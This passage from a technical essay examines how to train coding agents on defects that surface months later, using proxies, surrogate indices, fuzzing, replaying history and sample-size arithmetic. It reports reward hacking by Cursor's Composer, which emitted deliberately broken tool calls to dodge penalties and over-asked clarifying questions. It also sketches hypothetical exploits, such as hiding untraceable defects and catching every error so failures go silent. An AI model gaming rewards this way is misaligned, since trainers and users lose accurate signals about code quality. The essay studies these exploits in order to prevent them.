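- The three figures are consistent only if about half of the test commits introduced bugs. Among the 10,000 changes in the earlier example, of which 2% are defective, the same model would flag 184 defective changes and 118 clean ones. Its precision would be 61%.
- One table gives the simpler model CodeBERT an F1 of 0.65, and another gives it about 76%. CodeBERT's reported recall and false-positive rate imply an F1 of about 0.75 on a half-buggy test set, and a precision of 0.65. The first table therefore seems to list precision as F1.
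- Qu collected the data in January 2026, so any known bug from a 2024 commit had surfaced within about two years. Bugs that take longer could only have counted as safe commits or been left out.
- As a demonstration, Qu reports that VulnBERT rates the commit behind a 19-year-old bug as 72% likely to be risky. That commit dates from 2006, so the model may have seen it in training.

Qu acknowledges that VulnBERT can't detect logic errors that leave no visible pattern in the code and has trouble with bugs that span several files. A's missing check became dangerous only when other changes added calls to the function, and a score computed on day 0 could not account for those calls.

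Some of the hand-written features only count certain calls, such as those that take and release a resource. An agent rewarded for a low risk score could lower it by adding a release call in the wrong place, which might itself be a bug.

### Cursor's training on user responses

User reactions take a little longer to arrive than these scores, but they come from people who need the code to work. Augment Code claimed in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) that training on developers' normal editing had improved its code-completion model as much as doubling the model's size would. Cursor has since described a similar approach for Composer, its coding agent.

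Jackson and colleagues call the method real-time reinforcement learning. Cursor releases a version of Composer to users, records how they respond and turns the responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, runs automated evaluations to check that the new version isn't worse, and releases it. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from user interactions and takes about five hours, so almost all the feedback concerns the version being trained, which avoids the problems of stale data. Users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit.

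Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With the improved version, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. None of these figures measures late defects. They are the company's own figures, published without baseline rates or margins of error, and Cursor doesn't specify how long an edit had to stay in the code to count.

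Composer also found two ways to exploit the reward:

- Composer issues its commands as *tool calls*, which have to follow a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to produce a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, so that it never received the penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and code it didn't write could not earn a penalty. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

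Training on late defects allows an exploit much like the first one. If a trainer discards every defect that nobody can trace to a change, an agent can avoid penalties by writing code whose defects are hard to trace.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users provide the feedback. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas users complain if they don't get what they wanted. The argument is good for failures that users notice. But A's user received a function that worked, had no reason to complain and kept it, so A would have earned a good reward on both of Cursor's user measures.

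### When a proxy is valid

Medical researchers often have to judge a treatment before they know how long patients will live, so they measure something earlier, such as tumour size. In 1989, Ross Prentice set out a condition under which such a substitute is valid. Let $W$ be the policy that wrote a change, $S$ the proxy signals, $X$ what was already known about the task, and $Y$ whether the change causes a late defect. The condition is

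$$P(Y \mid S, X, W) = P(Y \mid S, X)$$

Once the trainer knows the proxy and the task, knowing which policy wrote the change must not help predict a late defect. The policy must not affect late defects except through the proxy.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this condition also implicitly requires that no unobserved factor influence both the proxy and the late outcome. How heavily people use a piece of code could easily influence both, because heavy use brings more complaints and uncovers more defects. A trainer who ignores usage would therefore overestimate how much a policy that draws fewer complaints reduces defects.

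One proxy will rarely capture everything that matters, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several in *The Surrogate Index*. They use older data with both the proxies and the late outcome to learn what outcome to expect from each combination of proxies. This expected outcome is the *surrogate index*. They then compare the average index of treated and untreated people.

The method needs three assumptions. The treatment must be randomly assigned, or as good as randomly assigned after adjusting for known differences. The proxies must meet Prentice's condition. The link between proxies and outcome must be the same in the new data as in the old, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

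They tested the method on a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from the Riverside site and used three other sites to learn how early results relate to later ones. With only the first six quarters of data, they could estimate the effect on employment over all nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data.

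They also give an example of how a proxy can fail. People who click on informative advertisements tend to buy the product, so clicks look like a good proxy for sales, but a clickbait advertisement gets many clicks without making anyone more interested in buying.

Code that reads well but hides a rare fault is the equivalent of clickbait. Suppose users complain about 10% of an old policy's 10,000 changes. Of these, 11% later prove defective, compared with 1% of the others. Training on user reactions produces a new policy that halves the number of complaints, partly by writing shorter, tidier code without checks for unusual input. The missing checks double the defect rate among changes that draw no complaint.

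| | Old policy | New policy, predicted | New policy, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a complaint | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Defective changes among them | 110 | 55 | 55 |
| Changes without a complaint | 9,000 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Defective changes among them | 90 | 95 | 190 |
| Total defective | 200 | 150 | 245 |

The surrogate index predicts 25% fewer defects, but the new policy causes 22.5% more. Prentice's condition fails because a change without a complaint has a 1% chance of being defective under the old policy and a 2% chance under the new one. Statisticians call a short-term gain that comes with a long-term loss the *surrogate paradox*.

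This kind of failure is more likely in training than in medicine, because training changes a policy in whatever direction raises the reward, while a drug doesn't change in response to tumour measurements. If users are happier in the first hour when the policy leaves out checks, training on their reactions will make it leave them out more often.

Adding more proxies helps, because the agent then has to do well on all of them. It also helps to combine the proxies into a prediction of the late outcome, called a surrogate index, and optimise that. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared this with optimising early revenue directly, where the late outcome was revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month revenue. A policy that directly optimised revenue over the first one to six months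 did not detectably beat the existing policy.

Prentice's condition can be tested only on data that records the treatment, the proxies and the late outcome together. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of proxies that have passed such tests. A coding company could start one with data from old policies whose defects have had time to surface. But a proxy that worked for policies trained on something else may stop working for a policy trained to maximise that proxy, so the company would have to keep testing its proxies.

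### Revising the estimate as evidence arrives

A trainer can use both an early proxy and the late outcome. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) estimate the late outcome from early evidence and revise the estimate as more evidence comes in. They developed the method for Spotify, which wanted to recommend new podcasts that people would still be listening to 60 days later.

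This is a *bandit* problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and gets data only on the ones it chooses. For each podcast, the algorithm keeps an estimate of long-term listening and of how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both with each day of listening data. It then draws a random value from each podcast's range of plausible results and recommends the podcast with the highest value, so podcasts with little data are still recommended sometimes.

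Zhang and colleagues compared several approaches in simulations using real listening data for 200 podcasts. One used only whether a listener came back the day after discovering a podcast, and it kept making poor choices however long it ran. Another waited for the full 60 days of data and did about as badly until the first results arrived. A third revised its estimates daily and did almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm that had all 60 days of data immediately.

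In a harder simulation, a new podcast replaced the oldest of the 60 available each day. Waiting for the full result was no better than using the next-day proxy, because a podcast was gone by the time its full result came in. Revising daily cut the losses by more than half. Coding models also change quickly, so a trainer who waits for late defects may face the same problem.

For change A, a trainer could keep a running estimate of the probability that it is defective, starting from the overall rate of 2%. Suppose a risk model flags A, and that this model flags 60% of defective changes and 15% of clean ones. The probability becomes

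$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.60}{0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.15} \approx 7.5\%$$

The trainer repeats this calculation as each new piece of evidence arrives. In the complaint example, 45% of the old policy's defective changes and about 91% of its clean ones drew no complaint. Assume as before that 70% of defects are still hidden when the 90-day waiting period ends. Suppose that on day 125 a method that is right 80% of the time traces the fix to A. If a clean change earns 0 and a defective one earns −1, the expected reward is minus the probability of a defect.

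| Day | Evidence | Probability that A is defective | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | 2.0% | −0.020 |
| 0 | The risk model flags A | 7.5% | −0.075 |
| 0 | The user does not complain | 3.9% | −0.039 |
| 90 | Nobody has reported a defect | 2.8% | −0.028 |
| 125 | Someone traces the fix to A | 80% | −0.800 |

The calculation assumes the signals are independent given whether the change is defective. If the user is happy for the same reason that the risk score is low, the calculation counts the same evidence twice.

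Revising a reward is also harder than revising an estimate about a podcast because the policy keeps what it learned from the old reward, as it does with revised labels. The trainer has to make a second update for the difference between the old and new rewards, probably to a newer version of the model.

The method also depends on relevant history. When Zhang and colleagues used uninformative starting assumptions instead of ones learned from older podcasts, daily revision did about as badly as waiting. For a coding agent, that history comes from earlier policies, so the new policy in the complaint example would mislead the trainer here too. Unlike in that example, though, the policy's late defects would eventually correct the estimates.

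How much early evidence helps depends on how strongly it correlates with the final result. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a simple case with one early and one late outcome, early evidence is as good as having no delay if the correlation is perfect and doesn't help if the correlation is zero. In the complaint example, a defect is eleven times as likely when there is a complaint, but the correlation is only about 0.21 because most changes with complaints are sound. Complaints therefore explain less than 5% of the variation in which changes turn out to be defective.

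## Making hidden defects show sooner by testing and replay

User reactions and risk scores can only predict late defects. A trainer can instead try to trigger the failures early, by running new code on untried inputs or by putting it through months of later development in a short time.

### Fuzzing and sanitizers

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Most fuzzers today use code coverage to guide the search, according to *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026), which borrows the technique for another purpose. These fuzzers start from a few example inputs, make altered copies, run the program on each copy and record which code ran. Copies that reach new code become starting points for further alterations.

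Suppose a program crashes only on inputs that begin with four particular bytes. Random bytes would match about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte makes new code run, so the fuzzer keeps that input and goes on to the next byte. At about 256 tries per byte, it needs roughly 1,000 tries. (A real fuzzer needs more, because it also alters other parts of the input.)

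Some errors don't cause a crash. *Sanitizers* are checks that a compiler adds to a program to report such errors as they happen. One kind stops the program when it reads memory outside an array, which might otherwise return a plausible value. Another reports when two threads use the same memory without coordinating, often even if the result of that run was correct. This could help with race conditions, which tend to stay hidden for unusually long. But a sanitizer only checks code that runs, so tests or a fuzzer still need to run the code that contains the error.

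A fuzzer that calls A's function directly would probably try empty input almost immediately and expose the missing check on day 0. One that sends input to the whole program from outside could not expose it until B arrived on day 40.

### Rewarding code that survives fuzzing

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at the task behind A. All ten pass the tests, but three leave out the check. If the reward depends only on the tests, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. If an attempt must also survive fuzzing to get a return of 1, and fuzzing catches all three, the average return is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each attempt without the check then gets an advantage of about −1.5, and each of the others gets about +0.65. The penalty comes on day 0, and nobody has to trace it to a change.

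The reward has to require both, or the agent may learn to write empty programs, as a model did when its only reward came from an analyser. Masud and colleagues describe a similar safeguard in Posterior-GRPO, a training method that rewards a model's reasoning only when the resulting code is correct.

A crash under fuzzing isn't always a defect, though. If callers are supposed to filter out empty input, calling A's function directly with empty input causes a failure that could never happen in the real program and deserves no penalty. An agent could also avoid crashes by catching every error and returning an empty result, which would turn visible failures into silent ones, so the trainer also needs to check the program's output.

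Published work in this area mostly rewards the tester. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes CovRL-Fuzz, which uses coverage to reward a language model for generating inputs to JavaScript interpreters. It found 58 security bugs, 50 of them previously unknown. UTRL, from the same survey, is closer to what a trainer of coding agents needs. It trains one model to write tests that expose faults and another to write code that passes them. The survey reports that a small model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1, but that comparison doesn't show whether the code had fewer late defects.

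### AI systems that find old bugs

Language models can also look for faults by reading code and trying to exploit it. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. According to VentureBeat, human audits and fuzzing had missed that bug, although two network packets were enough to crash a server. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* mentions a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg.

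The run that found the OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but Anthropic could not have known in advance which run would succeed. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that the whole search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. That is at most about $20 per run and a few hundred dollars per finding. One such run for each of 10,000 changes would cost up to $200,000.

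Checking the findings takes longer than producing them. Anthropic ran the model on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by 22 May 2026 and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. If the rest are equally reliable, a trainer who penalised every finding without review would be wrong about one time in eleven. But the reviewed findings may not be typical, and they cover only security flaws.

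Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed kernel changes, provides more relevant evidence for new code. Its developers tested it on the bugs behind 1,000 recent kernel fixes, and it found 53.6% of them. Human reviewers had missed every bug in the test. At that rate, a reviewer would catch 107 of the 200 defective changes in the earlier example of 10,000 on the day they were merged. But if it also flagged 5% of the 9,800 clean changes, it would raise 490 false alarms, and only 18% of the flagged changes would be defective.

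### Discovery delays become harder to measure

AI bug finders should shorten the time it takes to find new defects, but at first they may make delays look longer, because searching old code turns up old bugs and raises the average age of the bugs found.

A trainer who relies on old delay figures will also misjudge new code. In the earlier example, 30% of defects surfaced during the waiting period, so a measured defect rate of 0.6% implied a true rate of 2%. Suppose better bug finders raise that share to 60% and the agents are just as careful as before. The measured rate doubles to 1.2%, and dividing by the old 0.3 gives 4%, so the agents appear to produce twice as many defects when only the search has improved. To compare two policies fairly, the trainer should run the same bug finder on both policies' changes at the same age.

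Project maintainers may also take a long time to fix a bug that was found early. They had received 1,596 reports from the Mythos search, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects. A trainer who traces defects from their fixes would still be waiting for most of the rest.

### Replaying a repository's history

A trainer can use the recorded history of a repository to test new code against later development:

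1. Go back to the snapshot just before an old change.
2. Let the agent write its own version of that change.
3. Apply the developers' later changes in order.
4. Run the tests after each one, including tests that developers wrote later.

Replaying 71 later changes, with a 30-second test run after each, takes about 36 minutes, even if the original development took most of a year.

In the invented repository, suppose the fix on day 125 came with a test that sends empty input from outside. A new agent attempts the task behind A and also leaves out the check. Its code passes that test until the replay adds B, then fails. The tests that existed on day 40 would have missed the defect, because none of them sent empty input through B.

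This turns one failure that was slow to appear into an exercise that later policies can repeat in under an hour. It doesn't give the original agent faster feedback on A, because nobody had written B or the test on day 0.

Replay fails when later changes, written for the original code, call functions that the new code doesn't have or edit lines that no longer exist. Even the developers' own changes can fail to apply in a different order. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) regrouped commits from seven projects into larger tasks and found that this often stopped the code from compiling or the tests from loading. Their system repaired many of these conflicts by adding missing dependencies between tasks or moving commits to another task. It postponed commits that still would not apply. On average, it could load 87.1% of the tests.

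A trainer shouldn't penalise an agent for a merge conflict, since the agent could not have known what the developers would write later. But discarding every attempt that doesn't merge would let an agent escape penalties by writing code that conflicts with later changes. The trainer could keep function names and inputs fixed, or have an agent rewrite each later change for the new code from a description of what the change was meant to do.

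### Building on an agent's own code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) combine both solutions. They delete the bodies of functions in a real repository and have an agent rewrite them until the existing tests pass. An agent then attempts the same later task twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the human original. The agent did worse on the agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

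The two versions led to different results in 454 cases, and the human version did better in 64.3% of them. Standard measures of the original code's complexity didn't explain the difference. The clearest sign in the code was a change to input validation or error handling, which multiplied the odds that only the human version would succeed by 1.83. This resembles A's missing check, but some of the agents had caused trouble by adding a check that rejected input the human code accepted, so rewarding more checks would not solve the problem. A language model that examined the failures on agent-written code linked only 20.6% of them to such changes, so these changes are also only part of the explanation.

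*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), which studied 100 three-step episodes, reaches a different conclusion. It attributes the extra difficulty of building on an agent's own history to test failures the agent left behind, not to code that is harder to maintain. Patel and colleagues had excluded rewrites that failed existing tests, so they could only measure subtler problems. Those problems matter more for late defects, because anyone who runs the tests can see the failures immediately.

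Other benchmarks test agents on longer stretches of development:

- **SWE-CI.** Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, took pairs of versions from real Python projects, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. One agent examines the tests that the old version fails and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds. The original benchmark had 100 tasks, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a published release with 226.
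- **SlopCodeBench.** Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, have an agent write a program from scratch and then extend it as new requirements arrive. One problem starts with a search tool for Python files and later adds other languages, which is much harder if the first version assumed Python throughout. The agent never sees the tests.
- **SWE-Milestone.** The agent builds a series of linked features on top of its own earlier work, in seven real projects.
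- **SWE-EVO.** Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-EVO*, ask for all the changes in a software release at once and test only the final result, so it is a large task but doesn't have separate rounds.

| Benchmark | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-CI | 100 tasks | Two Claude Opus models completed over half without breaking a passing test |
| SlopCodeBench | 36 problems with 196 stages | GPT 5.5 passed every test at 14.8% of stages |
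| SWE-Milestone | 98 linked tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.03% |
| SWE-EVO | 48 releases | GLM-4.7 completed 39.58% |

Le and colleagues describe 25% as the best result on SWE-EVO, but their results include a higher figure for GLM-4.7. That model completed only 4.17% with a different agent program, so the score depends heavily on the setup. Newer models probably do better on all four benchmarks. On SWE-CI, each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones.

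The failures show that mistakes accumulate. On SlopCodeBench, GPT 5.5 passed all the tests for new features at 28.1% of stages, almost twice as often as it passed every test. The difference comes from the 13.3% of stages where the new features worked but something from an earlier stage did not. On SWE-Milestone, scores exceeded 80% when agents started each task from the developers' code. When agents had to build on their own earlier code, they kept adding working features, but the old features they broke increasingly held them back.

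### From benchmark to training reward

These benchmarks are evaluations. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Orlanski and colleagues report using theirs as a training reward, and no published training run appears to have used any of the four this way.

SWE-CI's main score could be adapted for the purpose. After round $i$, let $a_i$ be the share of the gap in passing tests that the agent has closed, or a negative number if fewer tests pass than at the start. The score over $N$ rounds is

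$$e = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i}, \qquad \gamma \ge 1$$

A value of $\gamma$ above 1 gives later rounds more weight, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less. Suppose one agent scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 over three rounds, and another scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Both average 0.5, but with $\gamma = 2$ their weighted averages are 0.63 and 0.37.

The trainer would still have to work out which round caused a later failure, but this is easier than in a real repository because every snapshot and trajectory is available. The trainer can return to one round, substitute another attempt and rerun the later rounds. The main obstacle is cost. One pass through a SWE-Milestone project with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $88, so a group of ten attempts would cost about $880.

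### Failures that a simulation leaves out

A simulated future contains only failures that its builders thought of or that history recorded. SWE-CI, for example, uses stretches of history in which a project's external libraries stayed the same. This keeps the old code running but excludes failures caused by a library update. A replay run on the day the ElasticSearch plugin code was written could not have included GitHub's later change to its interface.

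A fuzzer that generated policies with blank fields would probably have found the crash in the Google Cloud outage before release. It would not have shown that restarting many copies of the program at once could overload their shared database, because the overload depends on the size and timing of a real deployment.

Fuzzing also doesn't show how much a fault matters to users. A fuzzer would report the same crash in A's function whether users sent empty input every minute or once a year.

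Early testing also changes which defects are left for late feedback. If it caught 107 of the 200 defective changes, the other 93 would mostly contain defects that the tools are bad at finding. The trainer would still need late feedback to learn from them, but would have fewer than half as many examples.

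## How delay and noise raise the number of samples needed

Late defects are scarce even before early testing removes some of them. In the earlier example, only 200 of 10,000 changes are defective, and 60 of those defects surface during the waiting period. A trainer needs to know how many changes it takes to distinguish a policy that writes fewer late defects from one that was lucky.

### Most groups contain no defect

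The group comparison that Golubev and colleagues use comes from GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), which provides no training signal when all attempts in a group get the same return. This is a minor problem when tests provide the reward. For example, a model that solves each task 20% of the time fails all ten attempts in only about 11% of groups.

Now let the return be 1 for a change with no known defect and 0 for a change with one. If each change independently has a 2% chance of being defective, the chance that a group of eight contains no defect is

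$$(1 - 0.02)^8 \approx 0.85$$

So about 85% of groups give no gradient, and missed defects make this worse:

| | Every defect found | 30% of defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Changes labelled defective | 2% | 0.6% |
| Groups of eight with no known defect | 85% | 95% |
| Changes needed for 100 groups with a known defect | 5,400 | 17,000 |

Larger groups are more likely to contain a defect, but 1,000 changes still include only about 20 defective ones. If the trainer instead compared every change with the overall average, each clean change would get an advantage of +0.02 and each defective one −0.98, so the large corrections would still come from the same 20 changes.

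The 85% is too low if defects cluster in certain tasks. Suppose each group consists of attempts at one task, a tenth of the tasks have a 20% defect rate, and the rest have none. The average defect rate is still 2%, but about 92% of groups contain no defect.

Groups of this kind are also hard to get from production, because a team merges only one solution to a task. The other seven attempts never reach real users. A trainer can replay those attempts against the repository's later history, or build groups from different tasks, but then the baseline for a mixed group no longer adjusts for differences in task difficulty.

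Groups that contain a defect produce very uneven updates. With one defective change among eight, the average return is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the defective change gets an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the others gets about +0.38. If the trainer attributes the defect to the wrong change, a harmless trajectory gets the −2.65.

### Telling a 2% defect rate from 1%

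Suppose a trainer wants to know whether a new policy has halved the defect rate from 2% to 1%. The same sample-size calculation applies to a single habit, such as checking for empty input, if the defect rate is 2% for changes without the check and 1% for changes with it. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that when only final outcomes have labels, any test of whether a step was correct must rely on the difference the step makes to those outcomes.

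The standard formula for the number of changes needed in each of the two sets, or *arms*, is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two measured defect rates. Setting $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$ gives the trainer a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none (the 5% level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $|p_1 - p_2|$ (80% power). With these values, $(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2$ is about 7.85.

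The term in square brackets is the noise. A change is either defective or not, so its label has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The denominator is the signal, the squared difference between the two rates. If every defect comes to light, the result is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0196 + 0.0099)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

Label errors considerably raise the number of samples needed. The last row assumes that, in both arms, the trainer also labels 30 harmless changes in every 10,000 as causing defects.

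| What the labels contain | Measured rates | Difference | Noise term | Changes per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every defect | 2.0% and 1.0% | 1.0 point | 0.0295 | 2,300 |
| 30% of defects | 0.6% and 0.3% | 0.3 points | 0.0090 | 7,800 |
| 30% of defects, plus false blame | 0.9% and 0.6% | 0.3 points | 0.0149 | 13,000 |

Missing 70% of the defects cuts the signal to 30% of its original size but the standard deviation of the noise only to 55%. When defects are rare, a trainer that finds a fraction $d$ of them needs about $1/d$ times as many changes for the comparison. False blame adds the same amount to both arms, so it leaves the difference between them unchanged, but it raises the noise back to 71% of the original.

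False blame also makes up a larger share of the penalties as the agent improves. At a true defect rate of 2%, the trainer penalises 60 defective changes and 30 harmless ones in every 10,000, so a third of the penalties are wrong. At 1%, it penalises 30 of each, so half are wrong. Showing that another round of training has reduced the true defect rate from 1% to 0.5% would take about 36,000 changes per arm.

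These figures assume that label errors are the same in both arms. If they differ, the estimate will be biased, and more data will make it more precise without correcting the bias.

Two arms of 13,000 changes each total 26,000. An organisation that merges 100 agent-written changes a day would need 260 days to collect them, plus the waiting period for the last ones.

### When the reward comes many steps later

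The calculation so far treats each change as a single decision, but an agent takes dozens of steps to produce each change. Reinforcement learning has two basic ways to connect a late reward to an early step, and delay causes trouble for both.

*Temporal-difference learning* keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ of the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next step:

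$$q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[r_{t+1} + q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

If the only reward comes at the end, the first episode changes only the estimate for the last action. The second episode can change the one before it, and so on. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that in this setting, if all estimates start at zero, the first update to an action $i$ steps before the last is $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update to an action ten steps before the last is one hundred-billionth of the reward.

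*Eligibility traces* speed this up by passing each correction back to all the earlier steps at once, with a weight that is multiplied by $\lambda$ for each step back. But at $\lambda = 0.9$, the value used in the paper's experiments, an action 50 steps before the reward gets only about 0.5% of the correction.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay. This is a stronger claim than their theorem, which covers only the first update from one reward and not the further corrections from later episodes. If an agent takes identical steps in every episode and always receives the same reward, the estimate for an action 50 steps before the last is about halfway to the right value after roughly 500 episodes at $\alpha = 0.1$, and the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the delay. Learning is slower when the agent's route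 varies, which is the case the paper is about, because a correction can travel back only through steps that the agent repeats.

The other way is to wait until the end and use the whole return for every action, as Golubev and colleagues do. Nothing has to travel back step by step, but the return also contains the effects of everything that happened after the action. Without discounting, the variance $V$ of the return follows a rule that Arjona-Medina and colleagues derive from earlier work:

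$$V(s,a) = \operatorname{Var}[r] + \operatorname{Var}[q(s',a')] + \mathbb{E}[V(s',a')]$$

The first term is the randomness in the immediate reward. The second is how much the value of the next state and action, $s'$ and $a'$, varies. The third is the expected variance from then on, which follows the same rule, so the randomness of every later step adds up. The result assumes a finite number of states and actions, an episode that is sure to end, and states that contain everything relevant to the future.

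A second theorem gives the number of earlier estimates that one noisy late step makes noisier, assuming random connections between the states of successive steps. This number grows exponentially with the delay when the delay is short, but only linearly when it is long, because by then the noise has reached most of the states it can reach.

The paper tests both problems on small artificial tasks. In Trace-Back, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other pair gains 50 immediately and nothing later. In The Choice, the agent makes one decision at the root of a tree, after which its route and much of its final reward are random. RUDDER, which moves a late reward back to the steps that caused it, learned significantly faster than the standard methods on both tasks. On The Choice, its lead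 over learning from whole returns appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. The researchers designed these tasks to expose the standard methods' weaknesses, so the results show that the problems exist, but not how large they are for a coding agent.

### Steps of delay and days of delay

In all these results, delay means the number of decisions between an action and its reward. The agent that wrote change A made no further decisions on that task after day 0. If its trajectory had 40 steps, the first step was 39 decisions from the end, both when the tests passed and when production failed on day 121. As long as the trainer has stored the trajectory, the four-month wait does not make it harder to work out which of the 40 steps was the mistake.

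The distinction disappears if one agent makes every change to a repository and the trainer treats months of its work as a single trajectory. The delay could then be thousands of steps.

For separate changes, other people's work adds a different kind of noise as calendar time passes. If nobody had added callers like B and C, change A might have gone years without failing and been counted as clean.

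Attribution removes much of this noise, which reduces the number of samples needed. Suppose a trainer scores each change without attribution, by counting the defects found in the repository over the next four months. If 50 other changes contribute, each with a 2% chance of being defective, they add a variance of 50 × 0.0196, or 0.98. The change itself contributes only about 0.02. Even if every defect is found, the sample-size formula then gives about 156,000 changes per arm to tell a 2% defect rate from 1%, instead of 2,300.

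The software that a change depends on also keeps changing. Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, collected about 1,000 build failures at LinkedIn and found that 40% of the past fixes no longer built. Another 1% of the past failures now succeeded without any fix. Pinning the versions of external libraries and turning off automatic updates made about 20% of the failed fixes build again. A trainer who reruns old changes without these precautions would penalise many that worked when they were written.

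### Is one outcome per trajectory enough?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from labels for whole trajectories is no harder statistically than learning from a label for every step, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. Step labels may therefore help a trainer much less than the results above suggest.

Their method looks for a function $\hat r$ that gives each step a reward, chosen so that the rewards along each trajectory add up as closely as possible to its known return $R$:

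$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{trajectories}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

The trainer then uses $\hat r$ as if someone had labelled every step. With $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps each and returns between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $C$ measures *coverage* as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the policy visits them to how often the policy that produced the data does. Doubling the number of steps requires up to eight times as many trajectories for the same accuracy.

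The proof relies on different trajectories passing through the same state. If many beginnings and many endings meet there, a function $\hat r$ that fits all the totals can't be far wrong about either half. It could overrate an early step and underrate a later one so that the errors cancel in one combination of beginning and ending, but they would not cancel in the others.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) work out how many trajectories are needed to learn from a fixed dataset. When each of $H$ steps can earn a reward of up to 1 and the data has good coverage, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. No method can do better in the worst case. Their hardest example has only two actions and no randomness in how one state leads to the next, so the difficulty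 comes entirely from compressing $H$ rewards into one number.

Late defects violate most of the conditions behind these guarantees:

- Trajectories have to meet in shared states. A coding agent's state is everything it has read and written so far, and two attempts almost never reach the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models that treat each token as an action, coverage of states amounts to coverage of whole trajectories. That can be exponentially worse. If a new policy makes each of 40 steps only 1.1 times as likely as the old policy did, it makes the whole trajectory 45 times as likely.
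- The label has to equal the true return on average. If a trainer misses the same share of every kind of defect, the labels only shrink, which costs data but leaves the ranking of policies intact. If some defects are harder to find than others, the labels favour the code that hides them.
- The trajectories have to be independent samples from one policy in a fixed environment. Late feedback covers several model versions working in repositories that keep changing, and one failure may depend on several changes, as it did with A, B and C.
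- The return has to be the sum of separate step rewards. But A's omission would have done no harm if the agent had later tested the function on empty input and corrected it. The defect needed both mistakes, so neither has a fixed cost of its own.

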